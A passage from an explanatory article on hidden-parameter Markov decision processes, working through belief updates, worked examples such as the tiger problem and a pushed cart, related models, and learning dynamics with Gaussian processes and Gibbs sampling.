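# Hidden-parameter Markov decision processes: modelling changing dynamics and rewards as an unobserved task variable

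## Background: decision processes, hidden state and changing environments

A hidden-parameter Markov decision process (HiP-MDP) is a model of a family of related control problems that differ only in a few numbers the agent cannot see, such as the weight of a tool or the position of a goal. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) proposed it in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* so that an agent could use experience from one task in the next. One of their examples is an agent that swings bats of different weights and lengths and should not have to learn from scratch when it picks up a new one. Later researchers let the hidden numbers change over time so that the model could describe changing environments.

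The model rests on two older ones, the Markov decision process and its partially observable version. The bat will do to explain both.

### Decision processes

Start with a single bat whose weight the agent knows. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the swing with five ingredients:

- The state $s$ is the bat's current angle and speed of rotation.
- The action $a$ is the torque the agent applies.
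- The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.
- The reward $R(s, a)$ is a number, say 1 when the bat meets the ball at speed and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than early ones.

Under the Markov condition, the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). If the state of the swing held only the bat's angle, the condition would fail, since a bat at 45 degrees may be moving fast or standing still.

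The weight of the bat affects $T$. We can model the bat as a uniform rod 0.85 metres long that turns about one end on a level plane. A torque of 20 newton-metres, applied for 0.2 seconds from rest, turns a 0.9-kilogram bat through about 106 degrees and a 1.1-kilogram bat through about 87 degrees. The state, the action and the reward rule are the same in both cases, but a swing that is on time with the light bat is late with the heavy one.

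A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

The value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Discounting gives the same expected total as leaving rewards undiscounted and ending the task with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a task that lasts about a hundred steps on average. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. With an unlimited horizon, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and not on the time step.

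In reinforcement learning the agent does not initially know $T$ and $R$. It can estimate them from experience and then plan with the estimates (model-based learning), or it can learn values or a policy directly (model-free learning). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020), the standard algorithms converge to the optimal values under the assumptions that the rewards are bounded and that $T$ and $R$ do not change over time.

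### Hidden state and belief

Now suppose the agent must swing a bat without knowing its weight. It still sees the angle and speed, but these are no longer enough to predict what a given torque will do. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a set of observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent receives $o$, not $s'$.

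An agent could simply react to its latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot in an office building would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, which is not promising. To do better it needs memory, and a compact form of memory exists. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$ it computes a new belief $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

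$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum in the numerator applies the dynamics to the old belief, giving the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the agent has the right model and updates correctly, the belief is a sufficient statistic, so no further detail of the past would help the agent predict or act.

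A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows the numbers. A tiger sits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward's door pays 10 and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent may also listen, at a cost of 1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. It begins with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the formula just returns the old belief. After the agent hears the tiger on the left, the new belief is

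$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97$$

If the second sound had come from the right, the belief would have gone back to 0.5. With a single decision left, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only when the belief in "left" exceeds 0.90, which takes two sounds from the left. The best long-run policy is similar: listen until the growls heard on one side outnumber those on the other by two. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required margin rose from two to five.

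The sum over $T$ matters once the hidden state can change. In another of their examples, an agent is in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A step east moves the agent east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and a wall at either end stops it where it is. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each non-goal square. After one step east without reaching the goal, its beliefs on squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another such step, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent's movement has shifted the belief east along the row, and not seeing the goal has ruled out the third square.

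A policy for a POMDP assigns actions to beliefs. In effect, the agent faces a new MDP whose states are beliefs, and an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore, because it weighs an action that gathers information like any other, by its immediate reward and its effect on later rewards. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs even when there are only two states, and exact solutions are practical only for small problems.

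The bat of unknown weight fits this scheme if the state consists of angle, speed and weight, and the agent observes angle and speed exactly but not weight. The agent has no separate "listen" action and learns about the weight by swinging. If the bat lags behind the prediction for a light one, it is probably heavy.

### What goes wrong with pooled data

Many learning agents keep no belief at all. Suppose an engineer trains one on swings with both bats, with nothing in the data to mark which swing came from which. For the same angle, speed and torque, the data now contain two different outcomes. A learner that fits a single transition function to them ends up with a mixture,

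$$\bar{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid s, a)\, T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the hidden weight and $p(\theta \mid s, a)$ is the share of the data at that state and action that came from a bat of weight $\theta$. If the shares are equal, the average prediction for the 0.2-second push is about 96 degrees, which is too little for the light bat and too much for the heavy one. More data would not help. It would only fix the 96 more firmly. Learning a policy directly does not avoid the problem either, because the agent then settles on the one policy with the best average return across the bats, and this may suit neither of them.

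Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, observed this averaging in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a goal it cannot see, and the goal moves part of the way round a circle after every episode (one attempt from start to finish). The reward is minus the distance to the goal. A policy that sees only the position of the arm's tip does best on average by holding the tip at the centre of the circle, equally far from every goal. In other tasks, the wind, the target speed or the payload changed between episodes. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, "converges to an averaged behavior", which Xie and colleagues attribute to its mixing of all episodes in one store. Proximal policy optimization, which learns only from fresh experience, also ended with an average policy, even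 after 10 million steps. They ran each method with only three random seeds, too few to rank the methods precisely, but the averaging is what the mixture argument predicts.

How much harm it does to use one average model depends on the task. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, the 2016 conference version of their paper, began with cartpole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The pole's mass and length change the motion but not the best policy, because the cart should still go left if the pole falls to the left. In acrobot, the agent must swing up a double pendulum by applying torque at the middle joint, and a policy learned for one pair of masses generally does poorly on another. An agent that began with one model fitted to all the pooled data needed 15 episodes to get close to the best performance on a new pendulum, while an agent that estimated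 the hidden parameters as it went needed 5. When the task was to balance a bicycle of unknown height and mass, the agent with the pooled model was nearly 150 episodes behind.

The pooled model still beat learning from scratch on the bicycle. It also caught up eventually, because each new pendulum or bicycle stayed the same while the agent practised on it. An agent whose environment changes after every episode can't practise for that long in one environment, which is probably why the averaging in Xie and colleagues' experiments was permanent.

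An agent that favours recent data to keep up with a changing environment can forget what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020, revised 2022), gives the example of an agent that drives a taxi through morning rush hour, lunchtime and evening rush hour. If the agent adjusts its policy only to current traffic, by evening it has unlearned the morning and has to learn it again the next day. Like an agent that learns one average policy for all conditions, it lacks a variable that represents which condition it is in.

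### Two ways to describe a changing environment

An environment is non-stationary when the dynamics or rewards the agent encounters change over time. Khetarpal and colleagues distinguish two ways of describing this.

In the non-stationary function view, the transition and reward functions depend on time, written $T(s' \mid s, a, t)$ and $R(s, a, t)$. Padakandla describes such an environment as a sequence of MDPs with the same states and actions, where each MDP holds until the next changepoint. The sequence can range from a single ordinary MDP with no changepoints to a new MDP at every step. A good time-independent policy is no longer guaranteed to exist, so the agent may have to search among policies that depend on time and the whole history, a space too large to search directly.

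Padakandla's example is a traffic signal. The state is how full each lane is, the action is the length of the green phase, and the rate at which cars arrive varies with the time of day. In the time-dependent description, $T$ at eight in the morning differs from $T$ at noon.

An agent can learn nothing about an environment that changes arbitrarily, so researchers who use this description restrict the changes. One common restriction limits the rate of change, so that $T$ or $R$ changes by less than $C\,|t - t'|$ between times $t$ and $t'$, for some constant $C$. Another requires the functions to stay constant between changepoints. Khetarpal and colleagues observe that methods built on such assumptions generally react to changes after they happen and do not try to learn the pattern in which conditions follow one another.

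In the partially observable view, the environment follows fixed laws, but the agent cannot see all of its state. The arrival rate of cars is then a hidden component of the state, and a single transition function covers the whole day. Khetarpal and colleagues consider this view more realistic for human experience, because the laws of physics rarely change, while other people constantly change their behaviour for reasons we cannot see.

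They call the two views complementary, and there is a formal reason for this. Any MDP whose $T$ and $R$ depend on time becomes a POMDP with fixed dynamics if we add the time $t$ to the state and hide it. Conversely, any POMDP can be viewed as a non-stationary MDP. The choice is therefore a matter of convenience. The time-dependent description is easier to connect with the rest of machine learning, while the partially observable one is easier to analyse, because the system as a whole is stationary and has well-defined long-run behaviour.

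Treating $t$ as a hidden state gains little in practice, though. Its value never repeats, so what the agent learned at one moment need not apply at any other, and Khetarpal and colleagues concede that a POMDP built from arbitrary change remains unwieldy. The POMDP formulation helps when $t$ can be replaced by a variable with few dimensions whose values recur, or at least resemble one another. Xie and colleagues write that every non-stationary MDP is a special case of a POMDP, but that using what is known about the hidden part can avoid the need to solve POMDPs in general.

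The hidden-parameter model takes the partially observable view. Its hidden variable is $\theta$, a short list of numbers that fixes the dynamics, the reward or both. In the original version, $\theta$ stays constant throughout a task. Konidaris and Doshi-Velez, in their 2014 overview *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, liken $\theta$ to the hidden state of a POMDP and the visible state to its observation. For the bat, $\theta$ is the weight, and the angle and speed are visible.

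## The hidden-parameter model and its assumptions

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris define a HiP-MDP as a tuple of seven parts, $\{S, A, \Theta, T, R, \gamma, P_\Theta\}$. Most of them carry over from the ordinary MDP:

- $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, which all tasks in the family share.
- $\Theta$ is the set of values that the hidden parameter can take. One value $\theta$ may be a single number or a short list, such as a bat's weight and length.
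- $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$ is the transition function, which now depends on $\theta$ as well as on the state and action.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor, both the same for every task.
- $P_\Theta$ is the prior, a probability distribution over $\Theta$. It describes how common each value is, before the agent has any experience of the task at hand.

Choosing a value of $\theta$ picks out one task instance, for example the task of swinging one particular bat.

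In this original version, only the dynamics vary, because the agent's goal is the same for every bat. In their 2014 overview, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris mention that the reward could vary too, but set that case aside. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) later defined a family in which hidden parameters determine both the dynamics and the reward. Some recent papers present this wider definition as the original. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), for example, credits it to the 2016 paper, where the reward was fixed.

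### What the assumptions buy

The tuple alone gives little indication of how hard the problem is. Most of the model's usefulness comes from the assumptions that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris make about $\theta$.

Every instance of a hidden-parameter MDP is assumed to be an MDP once $\theta$ has a fixed value, so nothing else is hidden. An agent could therefore ignore the family and solve a single instance with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This assumption is convenient for transfer, because the early tasks can supply data without special methods, but it also restricts what the model can represent. For example, if an agent handles cups holding different amounts of liquid, $\theta$ can be the amount. But if the liquid sloshes, its motion is also hidden and changes from moment to moment, so the cup's position and speed no longer form a Markov state.

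Hidden-parameter MDPs also assume that $\theta$ stays constant within an instance, as a bat's length does during a swing. All the data from one instance then depend on the same unknown $\theta$, so the agent can pool them to estimate it and doesn't need to model how $\theta$ changes.

The agent knows when a new instance begins, so it can discard its belief about the old $\theta$ and return to the prior, without having to infer from unexpected data whether the bat has changed.

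Each new $\theta$ is an independent draw from $P_\Theta$, so the order of past instances carries no information and the agent can estimate the prior from them as an ordinary sample. However, an agent that relies on this assumption cannot exploit any dependence between successive instances. In the robot-arm task of Xie and colleagues, the last goal was a good clue to the next one, but such an agent would start each episode with the same belief, spread over the whole circle of possible goals.

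Finally, a small number of parameters fully specifies an instance. For example, the transition table of an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 free entries, and an agent with no knowledge of the family would have to estimate them all. An agent that knows how $\theta$ enters $T$ only has to estimate one or two numbers, and a transition anywhere in the state space can help. The 2014 overview suggests solving many instances offline, so that at run time the agent only has to estimate $\theta$ and use the matching policy. This works best when $\theta$ is much smaller than the state space and a few transitions are enough to estimate it.

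According to the same overview, transfer is feasible to the extent that the dynamics vary smoothly with $\theta$ and the agent can either identify $\theta$ or safely ignore it. Even with smooth dynamics, a plan that works for one value of $\theta$ may fail for a nearby one. *Planning How to Learn* (Bai, Hsu and Lee, 2013) reports a simulated swing-up of the acrobot, a double pendulum, in which a fixed sequence of torques succeeded when the second link had mass 1.00 but failed when the mass was 1.01. The slight differences at each step build up over a long swing. So the agent may need a precise estimate of $\theta$, or a policy that reacts to what it observes along the way.

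### The same problem as a POMDP

A HiP-MDP is also a POMDP of a particular shape. Bai and colleagues set out the construction for robots with unknown physical parameters. The POMDP's state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and its transition function is

$$T'(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a) = T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\, \delta(\theta', \theta)$$

where $\delta(\theta', \theta)$ equals 1 if $\theta' = \theta$ and 0 otherwise. The first factor moves the visible state and the second copies $\theta$ unchanged. In Bai and colleagues' version the robot's sensors are noisy, so it has to keep a joint belief over $s$ and $\theta$. In a HiP-MDP the agent observes $s$ exactly.

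We can now put this into Bayes' rule for a POMDP:

$$b'(s', \theta') \propto O(o \mid s', \theta', a) \sum_{s} \sum_{\theta} T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\, \delta(\theta', \theta)\, b(s, \theta)$$

Most of this drops out. The agent knows $s$, so the sum over $s$ has a single term. The $\delta$ removes every term of the other sum except the one with $\theta = \theta'$. And because the agent sees the new state exactly, $O$ is 1 for that state and 0 for all others. What remains is a belief over $\theta$ alone:

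$$b'(\theta) = \frac{T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta} T(s' \mid s, a, \tilde\theta)\, b(\tilde\theta)}$$

Each value of $\theta$ gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the transition that just happened. For a continuous $\theta$ the sum becomes an integral. If the reward depends on $\theta$ too, the reward $r$ that the agent receives is further evidence, and its likelihood enters as another factor:

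$$b'(\theta) \propto p(r \mid s, a, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

When $\theta$ is the place of a goal and has no effect on the motion, the reward factor does all the work.

Applying the update $n$ times, with fixed rewards, gives

$$b_n(\theta) \propto P_\Theta(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{n} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)$$

The order of the factors makes no difference, so a transition from the first step counts as much as one from the last. This is correct only if $\theta$ stays constant. A value of $\theta$ with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. If an engineer gives the agent a prior that gives no probability to masses above 1.1 kilograms, the agent will never conclude that it is holding a 1.5-kilogram bat.

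The tiger problem nearly has this form, since listening does not move the tiger. In *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016) proved more generally that a POMDP is equivalent to a set of MDPs indexed by $\theta$ if its only hidden variable has finitely many values and is either constant or changes by a deterministic rule.

The hidden-parameter form can represent noisy evidence about $\theta$ if the visible state includes the latest observation. In the tiger problem, $\theta$ is "left" or "right", and the visible state records what the agent last heard. In the MDP with the tiger on the left, listening leads to "heard left" with probability 0.85 and to "heard right" with probability 0.15. In the other MDP, these probabilities are swapped.

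The equivalence holds for a game that ends when the agent opens a door. In the original game, the tiger then goes behind a random door and play continues. The hidden variable is therefore no longer constant, so Chen and colleagues count that game as a POMDP outside their class. One could still treat each round as a new task instance, because the agent knows when it has opened a door and the tiger's new position is drawn independently.

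### A worked example: the pushed cart

An agent pushes a cart along a straight track and sees its position $s$. A push of strength $a$ changes the position by

$$s' - s = \theta a + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\, 0.04)$$

Here $\theta$ is how far the cart moves for a push of strength 1, and it is smaller for a heavier cart. The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior is $\theta \sim N(1,\, 0.25)$, so about 95 percent of carts have a $\theta$ between 0 and 2. (A normal distribution also allows a few carts with a negative $\theta$, which would roll towards whoever pushes them. That is the price of easy arithmetic.)

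It is simplest to work with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has precision $1/0.25 = 4$. A normal prior times a normal likelihood gives another normal distribution, and the precisions add. A push of strength $a$ contributes $a^2/0.04 = 25a^2$. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in position after push $a_t$, the belief after $n$ pushes is normal with

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{4 + 25\sum_t a_t^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{4 \times 1 + 25 \sum_t a_t \Delta_t}{4 + 25\sum_t a_t^2}$$

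Doshi-Velez and Konidaris track a new instance with the same calculation for several parameters, in which each transition adds a term to a precision matrix.

Suppose the agent pushes with $a = 1$ and the cart moves 1.6. The mean goes from 1 to $(4 + 40)/29 \approx 1.52$, most of the way to what the agent saw. If it goes on pushing with $a = 1$, the variance after $n$ pushes is $1/(4 + 25n)$:

| Pushes | Variance of belief about θ | Standard deviation | Variance of the predicted next move |
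|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.19 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.0078 | 0.09 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 0.06 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.040 |

The first push cuts the variance to about a seventh, and no later push reduces it nearly as much. The last column adds the noise of the next move to the uncertainty about $\theta$. After ten pushes, almost all the remaining variance is noise, which knowing $\theta$ better would not remove.

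How much the agent learns depends on how hard it pushes. A push of strength 0 adds no precision, and a push of strength 2 adds 100, as much as four pushes of strength 1. The cart's position does not enter the formula, so whatever the agent learns at one end of the track holds at the other.

The agent estimates $\theta$ much better if it knows when a new instance begins. Say it has pushed ten times and its posterior mean for $\theta$ is 1, and then someone swaps the cart for one with $\theta = 2$. An agent that knows about the swap returns to the prior, and a single push that moves the cart by 2 takes its mean to $54/29 \approx 1.86$. An agent that does not know adds the new push to the ten old ones and gets $304/279 \approx 1.09$. After ten pushes of the new cart, each moving it by 2, this agent's mean is still only 1.50. Its standard deviation is by then about 0.045, so it is very sure of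 a value about eleven standard deviations from the truth.

### Precursors and related models

Several research groups had worked with parts of this model before 2013. The broadest precursor is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics becomes part of the state. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, a doctoral dissertation, called these enlarged states "hyperstates". With a belief $b$ over $\theta$, the optimal value satisfies

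$$V^*(s, b) = \max_a \Big( R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, b, a)\, V^*(s', b') \Big)$$

$$P(s' \mid s, b, a) = \int b(\theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)\, d\theta$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief. This is the form in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent averages its predictions over everything it believes possible, and it also takes into account that its belief will have changed by the next step. For the cart, a hyperstate is just three numbers, the position and the mean and precision of the belief. In general the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as Duff noted, and exact solutions are out of reach.

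*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) points out that the best policy for a Bayes-adaptive MDP cannot do better on average than the best policy given the true model. The performance of an oracle, an agent that is told the true $\theta$, is therefore a sensible upper limit in experiments.

A HiP-MDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP with a particular kind of prior. When an agent knows nothing about a discrete MDP, a standard choice is to count the outcomes of each action in each state separately, so a transition in one state gives no information about any other. In the hidden-parameter model, all states share a single $\theta$, so the agent can learn about the whole track from one push.

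Models with mixed observability separate the variables the agent observes from those it does not. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. A belief over all combinations has 12,500 dimensions. If the vehicle can measure its depth and orientation accurately, it needs a belief over only the 100 positions, and the planner works with 125 separate spaces of 100 dimensions each. A HiP-MDP reduces the belief in the same way, with $\theta$ in place of the position. According to Chen and colleagues, every POMDP can be written as a mixed-observability model, so separating observed from hidden variables is not a restriction by itself. The HiP-MDP is a special case because $\theta$ is constant, whereas a mixed-observability model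 allows the hidden variable to change, as the vehicle's position does when it moves.

Fern and Tadepalli introduced hidden-goal MDPs in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010) for software that helps a person without knowing their goal, such as which folder a computer user is looking for. The hidden variable is the goal, which the user picks from a finite set at the start of an episode and keeps until the end. The assistant sees everything else, including the user's actions, which are its evidence about the goal.

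Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that planning can be hard in the worst case even when the hidden variable is constant. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, the same class as for general POMDPs, even if the environment itself responds deterministically. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

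The proof turns a logical formula into an assistance problem. The user secretly picks one clause of the formula as the goal, user and assistant take turns setting the variables, and the assistant scores 1 if the secret clause comes out true. Since the user's moves reveal nothing about which clause was picked, the assistant has to make every clause true to be sure of scoring. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, where a user's actions usually reveal the goal. A constant $\theta$ always simplifies the belief update, but whether it simplifies planning seems to depend on how early the agent can learn its value.

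In hidden-type problems, too, $\theta$ picks one MDP out of a finite set. The 2014 overview lists several such problems, including an interface that adapts to a user's unknown skill level and the choice of a golf club. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris distinguish their model from these by its continuous $\theta$. An agent that has learned only two separate types of bat cannot predict the motion of a third. If it has instead learned how weight changes the swing, it can predict the motion of a 1.0-kilogram bat from experience with bats of 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms.

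The closest precursor is the work of Bai and colleagues, who already modelled $\theta$ as continuous, constant and hidden. They took the model of the family as given, whereas Doshi-Velez and Konidaris aimed to learn it from data. Bai and colleagues computed a policy offline for an acrobot whose second link had an unknown mass between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy averaged a reward of 0.62 with 1,000 sampled masses and 0.71 with 50,000, compared with 0.76 for an oracle. The larger computation took 16 hours on a desktop computer of the time.

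In the second task, a car had to get past a pedestrian whose direction and speed it did not know. The policy with the heaviest collision penalty had no collisions in a million simulated runs. A policy that kept the same kind of belief but planned only for the average pedestrian collided in 44 percent of 1,000 runs. The real pedestrian may move very differently from the average one. The successful policy braked earlier, while it was still unsure, and took 6.8 seconds to pass, compared with 6.4 for the oracle. This result supports hedging more than deliberate exploration, because the planner's heuristic looked one step ahead and then assumed that everything would be known.

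Contextual MDPs came slightly later. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines them by a function that assigns an MDP to each context. All the MDPs share the same states and actions, and the context is fixed for an episode. The paper focuses on contexts hidden from the agent, such as the age of an unknown visitor to a website, and treats visible contexts as the simplest case, in which the agent can learn one model per context. It assumes no prior over contexts, which the environment may choose in any way, even adversarially. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris use the term "parametrized skill learning" for the case where $\theta$ is visible.

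Hallak and colleagues also object to including a constant context in the state, as the POMDP form does. No transition leads from one context to another, so the enlarged state space splits into unconnected pieces, and they argue that a learner then generalises less well. This is a good objection to an algorithm that treats $(s, \theta)$ as a single state and learns each piece separately. It is weaker when $\theta$ is an input to one shared transition function, because data from every instance then help to fit that function.

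Researchers now use the name HiP-MDP more loosely than they did at first, so recent papers that use it may not keep all the original assumptions. For example, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) applies it to an agent that works with an unfamiliar partner, and includes a transition function for the hidden parameter, which can change during an episode in response to the actions of both.

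*Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) orders models by how the hidden variable can change. The variable may be drawn once per episode, as in the original HiP-MDP, or follow its own Markov chain, as in a hidden-mode MDP. The chain may also depend on the state or the agent's actions, and the most general case is the POMDP. In their 2016 paper, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris propose, as future work, extending the HiP-MDP to parameters that shift slowly and parameters that occasionally jump, as when an agent steps from one kind of surface onto another.

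## Learning the family of dynamics from data

The belief update for $\theta$ requires a model of how $\theta$ enters the dynamics. Bai and colleagues had the acrobot's equations of motion, with only one mass unknown. Engineers can sometimes derive such equations, for instance for a cup that holds a given mass of liquid, but Doshi-Velez and Konidaris expected the necessary simplifications to make the resulting model brittle. They instead learn the dynamics from a large batch of recorded transitions from several task instances. The data show which transitions came from the same instance, but not the true value of $\theta$. The learner must infer how many hidden parameters matter and how each one affects the motion.

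### Shared functions and instance weights

The model predicts how much each state variable changes in one step. Let $d$ be the state variable, $a$ the action and $b$ the task instance. Then

$$s'_d - s_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{kad}\, w_{kb}\, f_{kad}(s) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The functions $f_{kad}$ belong to the whole family, and each describes one way in which the motion can differ between instances. The weight $w_{kb}$ sets how strongly instance $b$ shows that difference. The filter $z_{kad}$ is 0 or 1 and switches factor $k$ off for predictions where it plays no part. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris fix the weight and the filters of the first factor at 1, so $f_1$ is the average dynamics and the other functions are corrections to it.

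Only the weights change from one instance to the next. Together they form a latent embedding, a learned vector that stands in for $\theta$.

In the first section's example, the same push turns the 0.9-kilogram bat through 105.7 degrees and the 1.1-kilogram bat through 86.5. If $f_1$ is the average, 96.1 degrees, and $f_2$ is 9.6 degrees, the light bat's weight on $f_2$ is 1 and the heavy bat's is −1. A 1.0-kilogram bat turns through 95.2 degrees, so its weight on $f_2$ is −0.1. The weight on $f_2$ falls as the mass rises, but not linearly. In a full model, $f_1$ and $f_2$ would vary with the bat's angle and speed, and the learner would have to find both functions.

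For the shapes it uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The values of the function at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris use a squared-exponential kernel, which for a single input is

$$K(s, s') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-s')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

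The length-scale $\ell$ controls how rapidly the functions vary (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). Suppose $\ell = 1$ and the learner initially predicts a change of 0 with variance 1 at every state. It then observes a change of 0.5 at state 0, without noise. The correlation between states 0 and 1 is 0.61, so the learner now predicts a change of 0.30 at state 1, with variance 0.63. At state 3 the correlation is only 0.01, so the prediction is still almost exactly 0 with variance 1. In *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression*, Wang (2020) attributes the method's wide use to this built-in measure of uncertainty and to its flexibility.

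The filters also need a prior, but the number of factors is not known in advance. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris use the Indian buffet process, a probability distribution over tables of zeros and ones with an unlimited number of columns. According to *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011), it suits models that describe objects by a potentially infinite array of features.

The Indian buffet process is named after a story about customers at an endless buffet. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, $\alpha$ on average. The $n$-th customer takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability equal to the number of people who took it divided by $n$, then tries $\alpha/n$ new dishes on average. A few dishes become very popular, and new ones appear more and more rarely. In the hidden-parameter model, each customer is the task of predicting one state variable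 under one action, and each dish is a factor. Cartpole has two actions and four state variables, so it has eight customers. With $\alpha = 2$, the setting that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris chose, each customer uses two factors on average, and the expected total number of factors is $2(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac18) \approx 5.4$. The data can raise or lower this number, but the number has a natural limit because a batch of ten instances cannot contain more than ten different transition functions.

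The weights of factor $k$ have a normal prior whose mean the learner estimates from the batch. For a new instance, this prior takes the place of $P_\Theta$, because it describes which weights were common in the past.

### Fitting the model

Exact calculations with a Gaussian process require inverting a matrix with one row per data point, and the work grows with the cube of the number of points. The cartpole batch could contain up to 315,000 transitions, so Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tracked the functions at only 750 support points. They picked these states from the data one at a time to reduce the largest error, because a few bad predictions can ruin a controller. For each instance, a Gaussian process fitted to that instance's data then predicts the expected change at every support point. These predictions form a complete table that covers even the states an instance never visited.

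To this table they apply Gibbs sampling, a way of drawing samples from a complicated joint distribution. The sampler takes one group of unknowns at a time, draws new values for it given the current values of all the others, and goes round again. After enough rounds, the draws behave like samples from the joint posterior. One round goes as follows:

1. Given the weights and filters, the values of the functions at the support points have a normal distribution, and the sampler draws from it.
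2. Given the functions, each instance's weights are the coefficients of a linear regression, and they too have a normal distribution.
3. For each filter, the sampler compares how probable the table is with the factor on and with the factor off. If the factor is on, the instances should deviate from the average in proportion to their weights. A filter tends to stay off when the data contain no such pattern.
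4. The sampler considers new factors. It tries several random sets of weights for a new factor and averages how well they explain the table. If it accepts the factor, it keeps one of the sets, favouring those that fitted well.
5. It updates the mean of each factor's weights.

In the second step, let $F_b$ hold the values of the functions for instance $b$ and let $\Delta_b$ be its changes at the support points, less the average dynamics. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, prior mean $\mu_w$ and prior variance $\sigma_w^2$, the distribution of the weights is

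$$\text{covariance } C_b = \left(\frac{F_b^\top F_b}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\sigma_w^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = C_b\left(\frac{F_b^\top \Delta_b}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_w^2}\right)$$

An instance with little data keeps weights close to the prior mean, and more data pulls them towards the values that fit best.

When a new instance arrives, the functions and filters stay as they are and the agent estimates only the weights. It stores its belief as a precision matrix $P$ and a vector $h$, which is $P$ times the mean. After each transition it computes

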